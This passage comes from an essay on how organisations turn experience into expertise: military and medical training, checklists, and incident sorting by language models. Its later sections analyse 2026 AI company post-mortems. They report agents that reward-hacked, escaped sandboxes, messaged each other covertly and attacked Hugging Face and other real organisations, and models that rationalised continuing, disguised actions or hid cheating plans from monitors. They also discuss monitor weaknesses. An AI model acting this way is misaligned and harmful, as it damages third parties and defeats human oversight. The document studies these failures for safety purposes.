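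*Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) compared 12 graduates with 12 people who had finished a 35-week classroom and laboratory course, and with 12 working technicians. The technicians averaged 9.6 years' experience, and their commands had picked them as especially capable. Teams of three spent two and a half days on faults taken from real requests for help, and about four hours on a computer security exercise.

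| Measure | Digital Tutor | Classroom course | Working technicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 140 | 87 | 100 |
| Share of those solved | 74% | 38% | 52% |
| Harmful changes left behind, per attempt | 0.30 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| Score in the security exercise | 44% | 45% | 69% |

The difference in faults solved was far too large to be due to chance, even though each group had only four teams. The difference in harmful changes was less certain. Fletcher and Morrison put the advantage over working technicians at 4.19 standard deviations, but this figure can't be compared directly with the 0.67 that Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found for debriefs. Team totals combine three people's work on dozens of problems, which evens out much of the variation between individuals. Dividing by that smaller variation produces a larger effect size.

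The comparison somewhat favoured the graduates too, because they had just finished a broad, up-to-date course, while technicians on large ships often specialise and may not have seen some of the material for years. But the working technicians solved fewer faults than the graduates even though the faults were of the kind their own ships had reported.

Testing people straight after a course doesn't show whether the skill lasts. A later version of the Digital Tutor trained 97 military veterans, most of them unemployed. Six months after graduating, all but one of those who had looked for work in information technology had found it, at a median salary of $73,000, about the usual pay for someone with three to five years' experience. This is encouraging, but the project had no comparison group, and job offers reflect employers' judgments of applicants rather than measured skill. Fletcher and Morrison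 also cite a sea trial of a different Navy program, in which two days' training on a laptop increased the area that sonar operators could search effectively by a factor of 10.5.

In the security exercise, the working technicians did best, although their lead over the Digital Tutor graduates could have been due to chance. The graduates did no better than people from the classroom course. The developers had found no suitable human tutor for security and taught much of it through lectures. This pattern suggests that the graduates' advantage elsewhere came from the expert teaching rather than the computer.

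### How interviewers turn experience into cases

The Navy could draw on a database of 20,000 requests for help, but most organisations have no such collection of hard cases and must get them from experts. Experts tend to give general advice when asked how they do their job. The critical decision method, which Gary Klein and two colleagues described in 1989, starts instead from one difficult incident in which the expert's judgement made a difference.

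The interviewer goes over the incident several times. First, the expert tells the story without interruption. The two then build a timeline and mark each point where the expert's understanding changed or another choice was possible. At each point, the interviewer asks what the expert saw and heard, what they expected to happen next, and which other actions they considered. The last questions are hypothetical, such as what a beginner would have missed. Interviews like these drew out the signs of infection that neonatal nurses had been unable to explain.

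To make a training case, a designer stops the story at each decision and gives the trainee only what the expert knew at the time. This protects trainees from hindsight bias, because they have to choose before they learn the outcome.

An expert may still remember an event as more orderly than it was, so it helps to watch the work as well. *Macrocognition* describes train drivers who failed to stop at signals. Researchers who interviewed the drivers and observed them at work found that each signal had a red light that was always on, so it gave drivers no information. The obvious explanation had been inattention, and one response was a programme called "Keep the Focus", but training cases about staying alert would have taught the wrong lesson.

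Some organisations record their experts without turning the recordings into cases. In 2019 Sandia, an American national laboratory, began filming interviews and workshops with nuclear specialists who were about to retire. Sandia's *Knowledge Management* describes how staff tag the recordings and store them in a searchable collection, but gives no figures on whether younger colleagues use them. Like a lessons database, a recording is useful only to someone who knows they need it.

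### ShadowBox

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in New York's fire department, found a way to show trainees an expert's reasoning without having the expert in the room. Trainees read about a developing emergency, and the story stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a short list, such as possible actions or signs to watch, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same list and why, and look for anything they missed that the experts noticed.

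Hintze had 29 newly promoted fire officers work through four scenarios in a day, and showed some of them a panel of experts' answers. On the last scenario, officers who had seen the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, compared with 73.6 for those who had not. He did not adjust for how well each group did at the start.

Klein helped turn the method into a product called ShadowBox. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, tested it on about 60 US Marines, using scenarios about dealing with civilians in places such as an Iraqi village. The training took three hours. Among Marines who saw the expert panel's answers, the share of first choices that matched the panel's rose from 46 percent in the first scenario to 59 percent in the fourth. Marines who never saw the answers finished at 44 percent. Klein and Borders describe the rise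 as a 28 percent improvement, but each scenario had only three or four decisions, so the Marines matched the panel on about half a decision more per scenario. Eight of the 29 Marines who saw the answers got worse.

It is also unclear whether agreeing with this panel was an improvement. Klein and Borders started with eight experienced people and removed five because their answers did not fit the approach they wanted to teach, building civilians' trust. They had reason to, since those five had fought overseas but had seldom worked cooperatively with civilians, and earlier interviews with 41 police officers and soldiers supported the approach. But this means the test measures whether Marines adopted a point of view. Klein and Borders acknowledge that they don't know how agreement with experts relates to job performance. They also measured agreement during the training session, so the result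 doesn't show whether the change lasted.

In a second trial, 30 Army lieutenants used tablets and took an average of 47 minutes. Agreement rose from 48 to 58 percent, but the trial had no comparison group.

Hospitals have since adapted the method. *Into the light* (Tallentire, Dick and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which junior doctors in Scotland watch short films of an experienced doctor handling an emergency and discuss each decision in small groups. Instructors found that doctors criticised the filmed expert more freely than they would a colleague. Most participants liked the sessions, but the evaluation relied on their comments, and people's opinions of a debriefing have been a poor guide to what they learned from it.

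### Practising before touching a patient

The best evidence that fast training can prevent harm comes from central line insertion, a common hospital procedure in which a doctor threads a tube into a large vein. Bacteria can follow the tube into the blood and cause an infection that can kill. Under a method called mastery learning, residents practise on a simulator until they reach a fixed passing score.

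*Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections* (Barsuk, Cohen and Feinglass, 2009) reports on one intensive care unit at an American teaching hospital, where 92 residents took simulation-based training. The unit's infection rate fell from 3.20 to 0.50 per 1,000 catheter-days, where one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day. Another unit at the same hospital had a rate of 5.03 over the whole period.

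A community hospital then tried the same course, as Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues report in *Dissemination of a simulation-based mastery learning intervention reduces central line-associated bloodstream infections*. Before training, residents got 35.5 percent of the steps right when inserting a line in the neck, and afterwards they got 93 percent. The unit had 20 infections in 5,235 catheter-days before the course and six in 4,670 afterwards, compared with about 18 expected at the old rate. The estimated reduction, adjusted for how ill the patients were, was 74 percent, with a margin of error from 26 to 91 percent.

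Neither hospital assigned residents to the training at random, and infection rates were falling at other American hospitals in the same years. *Outcomes of Simulation-Based Education for Vascular Access* (Okano, Mayumi and colleagues, 2021) pooled trials of similar training and concluded that it is still unclear whether it reduces harm to patients. Still, the two hospitals' results are more persuasive together than separately, because infection rates fell sharply after the same course at both.

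Skill on the simulator lasted fairly well. Barsuk, Cohen and colleagues (2010), in *Long-term retention of central venous catheter insertion skills after simulation-based mastery learning*, retested residents after six and twelve months. For catheters inserted below the collarbone, 47 of 49 residents passed at first, 29 of 34 after six months and 26 of 31 after a year. Different residents failed each time, so a hospital could not have predicted who needed a refresher. Skill in other procedures may fade faster. IVTeam's *Skill decline after CVC insertion simulation training* summarises a 2021 review of emergency procedures by Legoux and colleagues, in which most studies found that skill declined over time.

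The skill also seems to transfer to somewhat different patients. *Simulation-based training in ultrasound-guided pediatric central venous catheterization for anesthesiology residents* (2026) examines central lines in children, which residents seldom get to insert. After six simulator sessions, most of the improvement in the residents' ratings carried over to real patients, although a second measure of skill did not change significantly.

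### Checklists

A checklist lets people use some of an expert's judgement without having to learn it. In the best-known success, Peter Pronovost and colleagues introduced five simple precautions for central lines in 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan. They reported in 2006 that the average infection rate had fallen from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days within 18 months. Besides using a checklist, the units kept the equipment together on a cart, told staff their infection rates, and allowed nurses to stop a doctor who skipped a step.

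England copied the programme from 2009, and infections there fell by more than half. But they fell about as fast in units that had not yet joined, so the programme may have contributed little to the decline.

Surgical checklists have a similar history. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients after eight hospitals around the world adopted a World Health Organization checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, after the province began requiring hospitals to report whether they used a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The study covered more than 100,000 operations in each period, which was large enough to detect a halving of deaths. A randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals then found a large fall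 in complications.

The way hospitals introduced the list may explain much of the disagreement. Ontario's hospitals reported almost always using it, but a team can tick every box without having the conversations the list calls for. The nurse in the invented pump case likewise signed for a check that nobody had done. Ontario's patients also had a lower risk of death to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

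A checklist and training can work together. Barsuk and colleagues found that simulator training reduced infections further at a hospital that already used proven precautions. *Sustained reduction of catheter-associated bloodstream infections by simulator-training and self-assessment* (Zingg, Cartier and colleagues, 2011) describes how the University of Geneva's hospitals introduced a checklist, a ready-made kit, simulator training, feedback and three other measures. Because they were all introduced in the same year, it is impossible to tell which measure helped.

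A list can cover only what its writers foresaw. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, had an instruction about the pumps and followed it. Parker observes that even the best designers cannot anticipate every fault in a modern aircraft, and that technicians who rely on step-by-step guides and self-diagnosing machines get a false sense of security and then lack the skill to deal with a fault the guide leaves out.

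### Sorting incident reports with language models

A language model can read reports much faster than people, so it might help an organisation notice patterns in its own incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested whether models classify reports as well as experts do. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research each read reports of ten incidents and classified them in five ways, including by severity of harm and type of risk. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on answers, which MIT used to grade eight models.

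For ratings on a scale, such as severity, MIT measured agreement with a statistic called weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between two ratings, so large differences count for much more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two reviewers' kappa for severity was only 0.31, so their disagreement was 69 percent of the amount expected by chance.

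Several models matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on three of the five classifications. The hardest classification was the level of risk under the European Union's AI Act, on which four of the eight models did worse than chance. After MIT rewrote the instructions for that classification, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five. It also gave the same answer 94 percent of the time when asked again, compared with 69 percent for the least consistent model.

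This result may not be reliable because MIT improved the instructions using the same ten incidents it then used for grading, and because one incident changes the score for most classifications by ten percentage points. MIT plans a larger study with separate incidents for checking.

The comparison also favours the models. MIT compared each model with the reviewers' agreed answers, but compared the reviewers with each other. Suppose each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, independently, and their agreed answers are always right. Both reviewers will be right in 64 percent of cases and will make the same mistake in at most another 4 percent, so they will match in at most 68 percent. A model that is also right 80 percent of the time will match the agreed answers in 80 percent of cases, so it will appear to beat the reviewers although it is no better than either.

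Stronger models have come out since this test and may well sort reports more accurately. But two experts often disagree about how severe an incident was, and a better model can't solve that problem.

### Finding old cases

Language models may be more useful for finding similar incidents than for sorting them. An organisation could have a model compare every new report with all the old ones. This would remove one weakness of lessons databases, which is that someone has to suspect a problem before they look.

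In the case of the collision near Reagan airport, 90 of 172,518 mandatory reports from air traffic controllers described encounters between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. If a model had found 95 percent of these and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest, it would have produced about 86 relevant reports and 1,724 irrelevant ones, so roughly 19 in 20 would have been false alarms. A person spending five minutes on each could still have checked them all in about 150 hours, compared with more than 14,000 hours for the full set.

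The search would have helped the FAA, which had not seen the pattern in its own reports. It would have helped the airport's controllers and the engineers who wrote warnings after Davis-Besse less, because they already knew about the danger but could not get others to act.

### When a plausible cause ends the inquiry

Classifying an incident is much easier than explaining it. Every model beat the reviewers' level of agreement on MIT's classification of causes, but that classification covers questions such as at what stage of an AI system's life the harm arose and whether anyone intended it. A model can answer both correctly without being able to explain why the incident happened.

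Software failures provide a harder test, because engineers often know the true cause afterwards. In 2025 Junjielong Xu and colleagues published OpenRCA, a collection of 335 failures with the computer records from each. The best model they tested found the cause in 11 percent of cases. Models have since improved so much that this figure is out of date, but the method is still good because it grades a model on whether it finds what went wrong rather than on how convincing its explanation sounds.

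A fluent explanation can do the most harm when nobody has an answer to check it against, as in most accident investigations. A language model can supply, within seconds, the kind of acceptable cause that investigators tend to stop at. If someone gave a model the ward's report on the painkiller pump, it could write a clear and accurate account of how people misread decimal points. The report would not mention how the hospital chose the pump, so the model might not either, and a busy manager could reasonably think the investigation was finished.

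Experiments in medicine suggest that expertise gives only partial protection against wrong advice from AI. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast X-rays with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. Accident investigators have more time than radiologists, but they find out much less often that they were wrong.

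The same model could also lengthen an inquiry. With access to the hospital's records, it might find the three earlier reports of the same mistake, which the people who bought the pumps never saw. Much depends on what investigators ask for. They could request several competing explanations, each with supporting records and a fact that would rule it out. They could also follow ShadowBox's order and write down their own explanation before seeing the model's. Both precautions should make it harder to accept the first plausible answer, although an organisation would need to test them on past accidents whose causes it knows.

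### Where faster learning has worked

Training has saved the most time where someone already knew the right answer. Sherlock's designers knew where each fault was because they had put it there, and a Navy team could see whether a server was working again. The ShadowBox trials had only the majority view of three people as the standard for a right answer, so their results are harder to interpret.

Experts also had to be available to supply the cases and explain their reasoning, and feedback had to come quickly. A resident who breaks sterile technique on a simulator is corrected immediately and can try again, while an infection in a real patient appears days later and may have another source. These requirements are close to Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable intuition, because fast training works by giving people more practice and feedback. Such training can't create reliable signs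 where there are none, so it offers little help with a kind of accident that nobody yet understands.

An accident that has nearly happened once is a much better subject for simulator training. After the near-accident at Davis-Besse, Babcock & Wilcox had a correct analysis and a simulator, although the company would have had to change the simulator to reproduce the misleading readings. A few hours of practice could then have given operators at other plants the experience that only one crew had.

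## What AI companies' post-mortems show

In 2025 two AI companies published post-mortems on products that had got worse while the companies' tests still looked good. On 25 April OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its post-mortem, OpenAI traced the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened an older signal that limited flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and its other measurements were good, so it released the update. It then changed its rules so that problems with a model's behaviour can block a release even when the measurements look good.

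In September 2025, Anthropic published a post-mortem on three faults in the systems that run its Claude models. The faults overlapped for several weeks and made some of Claude's answers worse. In the worst hour, 16 percent of requests to one model went to the wrong servers. Users complained, but Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic responded with more sensitive tests, which it runs continuously on the live service, and better tools for investigating complaints.

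In both cases, people noticed the problem before tests detected it. OpenAI staff also noticed the first signs of a far more serious incident in 2026.

### How OpenAI missed its own warnings

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran in sandboxes and lacked the safeguards that customers' versions have, so that the results would reflect their full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release carried out much of the activity. The agents were trying to get a passing score without doing the task as intended, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

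In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the behaviour to training runs in the spring. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a message asking other agents for it on an internal service that many agents shared. OpenAI had provided the service only for installing software. Other agents found such messages and added their own, and the service became an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used it to reach the internet.

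| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Training and evaluations continued |
| 27 June | On-call responders | Agents in a hacking evaluation were exchanging messages and reaching into the research network | The responders advised that the run need not stop |
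| 5 July | Responders and the leaders in charge of incident response | Agents had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI staff | Hugging Face had suffered an attack | OpenAI asked whether the attack had affected its own data |
| 19–20 July | Responders | The agents' files contained Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

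The responders on 27 June knew the most important fact, that agents in separate runs were communicating. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with a much more serious break-in either did not know about the message board or did not grasp what it meant. As after Davis-Besse, the people with the right information did not make the decision.

Without that information, OpenAI treated the break-in as the result of a flaw in one piece of software. It closed the routes the agents had used, reported the flaw to the software's developer and restarted the evaluations. The rebuilt service had been running for less than two days when agents reached the internet through it again. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI recognised its part in the attack only on 20 July, when Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced some of the credentials OpenAI's responders had found.

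Some early signs were easier to misread than they now appear. The evaluation was designed to make models attack software, so staff who saw signs of an attack on 27 June were partly seeing what they expected. OpenAI accepts that some signals could have led to an earlier response, while noting that it has the benefit of hindsight. But the exercise did not call for isolated agents to send each other messages, and the responders had identified those messages at the time, so not all of the warning signs were visible only in hindsight.

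The delay also affected the model. The research model behind much of the attack had trained while agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the model had increasingly probed off-limits systems as training went on, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. A model in training can learn from an incident that its developers overlook, whereas a reactor's valve does not become more likely to stick because a warning went unanswered.

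Many of the agents also had tasks that may have been impossible. No model had solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents on hard tasks tended to work for longer, which gave them more time to find the message board, so the difference may not be due to impossibility alone. The figure is still a good reason to check that a task has a solution before giving it to thousands of agents.

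### The new escalation rules

OpenAI is extending automated monitoring to its training runs and evaluations. The monitors read models' written reasoning as well as their actions, and the most severe alerts go to security and research staff at any hour. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds.

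OpenAI is also drawing up a list of behaviour that staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents. It plans to specify which teams take part in each response and who has the authority to pause work, isolate systems, warn other companies and approve a restart.

On 27 June the responders needed a reason to stop the run. Under the 30-minute rule, they would have needed proof that the alert was false to let it continue. They could not have had that proof, because they had already confirmed what the agents were doing. The rule would probably have stopped the run, provided that the monitors had classed the alert as severe. The rule on restarts addresses a different mistake. Evaluations resumed on 7 July even though the leaders of the response did not understand the message board.

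A strict rule can wear people down if most alerts are false. Suppose monitors check 20,000 runs a day and wrongly class one in 1,000 as severe. Staff would get 20 false alarms a day, each with a 30-minute limit, and have a strong incentive to clear them quickly.

OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it is easier to catch an incident the company has already studied than to catch the next one, and people inside OpenAI had noticed the behaviour weeks earlier anyway. In an outside test in October, two researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models.

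### How Anthropic learned from OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day of the review, had found three incidents by the end of the second day, and published its account on 30 July. The incidents involved six runs, and the earliest dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had been able to reach had not noticed anything.

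All three incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then stopped after concluding that its target was real.

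This is a clear case of one company learning from another's failure, whereas the heart surgeons in Massachusetts did not seem to learn from deaths at other hospitals. Anthropic made its own disclosure nine days after OpenAI's. OpenAI only had to give Anthropic a reason to look through records that had seemed unremarkable, and did not have to identify the fault in Anthropic's evaluations.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, turns some of the lessons into practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic asks them to verify before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, confirm that the task has a solution, and monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to tell the model which systems it may attack, and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open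 by mistake, "You do not have internet access" is false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as simulated, but "You should not access the internet" still makes sense. Like moving trailers away from a refinery's dangerous equipment, changing the wording takes little effort and helps whatever the deeper cause turns out to be.

The first search, in July, missed a January incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added it in September as the fourth incident. The July search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, and they missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic's staff came across those runs in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR.

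Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. It first filtered them for signs of internet access, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. But four known cases are too few to show how much a search misses. If a search had a 47 percent chance of detecting each incident, independently of the others, it would still find all four about one time in 20. Anthropic had also studied these cases before the search, so they were a fairly easy test.

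### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In OpenAI's incidents, it said, agents had broken out of a sealed environment, whereas Claude had gone through an open connection. It also said it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in the spirit of a blameless post-mortem. Attribution theory would predict this emphasis on circumstances in a company's explanation of its own failure. But Anthropic also had evidence for its explanation, because the models had repeatedly described the internet as part of a simulation in their written reasoning.

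By 31 August Anthropic had added two faults in the models to its explanation, and on 9 September it withdrew its original emphasis. It now thought that the models had shown biased reasoning, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on. It also found recklessness, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

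The most informative evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, change the information it is given and see whether it acts differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, the model became more likely to mention possible harm to real people, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had acted as it did only because it believed it was in a simulation, correcting that belief should have had a larger effect.

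Other tests supported the same conclusion. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the information it had received during the incident, one piece at a time and without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. When researchers questioned the model about possible harm, it admitted more if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. Studies of the model's internal activity suggested that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state, but Anthropic regards this evidence as weak.

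Resampling also changed the assessment of the internal research model. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat encouraged that this model, the most recent of the three, stopped when it recognised a real target. When researchers reran the same situation, it usually continued the attack. Anthropic had drawn a favourable conclusion from what may have been a lucky outcome, as people do after a near miss. Opus 4.7 behaved differently from both other models. It had recognised in its written reasoning that its target was a real company, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

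An AI company can edit the transcript of a model's run and repeat a decision many times to test whether a supposed cause makes any difference. The Texas City investigators could not take the operators back to the moment when the tower was overfilling, correct the level gauge and see what they did. However, a model may recognise an edited transcript as a test, and a result from one point in a run may not apply to the rest of it.

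A separate incident also makes a purely operational explanation less convincing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access during a similar exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

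Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Examples appeared in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more common during training, so the training did not seem to reward them directly. Adding more training on good conduct reduced the behaviour, which may explain why newer models show less of it. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so it is hard to know how they would treat real systems.

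Many accidents have no root cause, so an investigation that doesn't find one has not necessarily failed. But without a root cause, the remedy is harder to judge. Anthropic can measure whether the behaviour becomes less common in its tests, but those tests had given no warning of behaviour this severe. One of its new monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's staff had made much the same mistake in July.

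### What outside investigators could examine

METR published a proposal on 28 July for how independent researchers could investigate such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wants them to answer: what the agents did, how their reasoning developed, whether they deceived anyone, and whether they might have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators should then try to trace the behaviour to particular training and judge whether the company's remedies would work. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

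The first such review was much smaller. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation and its planned remedies.

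| | METR's proposal | Review at OpenAI | METR's agreement with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site | Eight weeks, with an option to extend |
| Period examined | The incident and the training behind it | Mainly one week in July | The incidents, with access to transcripts from outside their dates |
| Staff | Interviews | Staff answered questions | Employees may share confidential information |
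| Findings | Does not apply | Published on 26 August | None published by late November |

Even so, the review corrected part of OpenAI's account. About 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes the agents as looking for solutions to copy, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. This matters for prevention because securing the answers would not stop agents from attacking the scoring system.

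The reviewers also warned about the quality of their evidence. In about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. The reviewers also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The review could not confirm OpenAI's account of how its staff missed the warnings. The sighting in late May came before the period the review covered, and its scope also excluded how responders handled the later alerts. The public therefore has only the company's own account of who knew what, which is the part other organisations could learn the most from.

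Critics objected that the review was not independent, because OpenAI set its scope, could redact the text and could decline to invite the reviewers again. By contrast, an airline cannot edit an official accident report. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues concede that incentives influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, because they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it.

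OpenAI also let the reviewers in while its own investigation was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back twice, the second time to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. A company trying to hide the facts would probably have avoided these steps. Nobody could have forced OpenAI to accept a review on these terms, and a bad experience might have persuaded other companies to refuse one.

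METR's agreement with Anthropic is closer to what METR had proposed. It covers all four incidents in Irregular's exercises, and Anthropic said it would give METR as much time as METR thought necessary. But in late November, more than ten weeks after Anthropic announced the agreement, METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents, perhaps only because the work is slow.

Giving outside evaluators good access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to its internal systems as employees have. The following month, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions,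 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of its risk report but redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

Outside researchers disagree about what would help most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, so outside testers need to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo is preparing to offer this service, so it has an interest in the answer, but the timeline supports its argument. Cotra, who was one of the reviewers at OpenAI, is more doubtful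 about what such access can achieve. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she says she thinks it is too early to talk of auditing, because companies do not yet make safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk.

### Training that acted on written reasoning

Anthropic had discovered serious problems in its training months before the July disclosures. Training environments supply the tasks and scoring used in reinforcement learning, and a flaw in one can reward a model for cheating. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, after noticing signs of this. By the spring the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them.

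Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because the model may learn to hide its reasoning instead of changing its behaviour. The company traced the mistake to several wrong settings in code that had become disorganised over time.

In April Anthropic froze all changes to its main training environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the underlying software, and the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat, and it put them back into use only after repairs and a new review. Rewards now have to follow an agreed specification, and new technical checks make accidental training on models' written reasoning less likely.

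The repair did not catch every problem. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training too long. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. OpenAI's 30-minute rule will depend on the same kind of human judgement.

To find out how much such flaws matter, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. The experiment is good evidence that flawed environments can produce behaviour like that in the July incidents, but it cannot show that they caused those incidents. Anthropic suspects that the April repair prevented worse incidents, which is plausible but impossible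 to check from the incidents alone.

An earlier experiment at OpenAI shows why the accidental training on written reasoning matters. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues deliberately penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but often kept cheating, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

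Training on a model's written reasoning, even by accident, can make that reasoning less reliable as evidence in later post-mortems. OpenAI, Anthropic and the outside reviewers all relied heavily on written reasoning to work out what had happened in July, and OpenAI's new monitors read it too. Anthropic published the cause of its mistake and the remedy, but did not say how many runs were affected or whether the model had begun to hide more.

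## Passing on judgement and memory inside AI companies

Several safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in 2026 still depend on someone's judgement. A responder at OpenAI has 30 minutes to decide whether an alert is false, and a reviewer at Anthropic decides whether to dismiss a warning about a training environment. People who have seen earlier alerts and mistakes should make these decisions better than people who have only read the rules.

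Engineers who monitor large training runs also rely on experience. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) describe this work as tricky and say it involves rules of thumb and on-the-spot interventions. Engineers can learn it through practice because a failing run often shows signs within hours or days. Senior researchers, who decide which ideas are worth pursuing, may wait months to find out whether they were right. People judging how dangerous a future model might be get the least feedback, so long experience is a weaker reason to trust their opinions.

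### How growth dilutes experience

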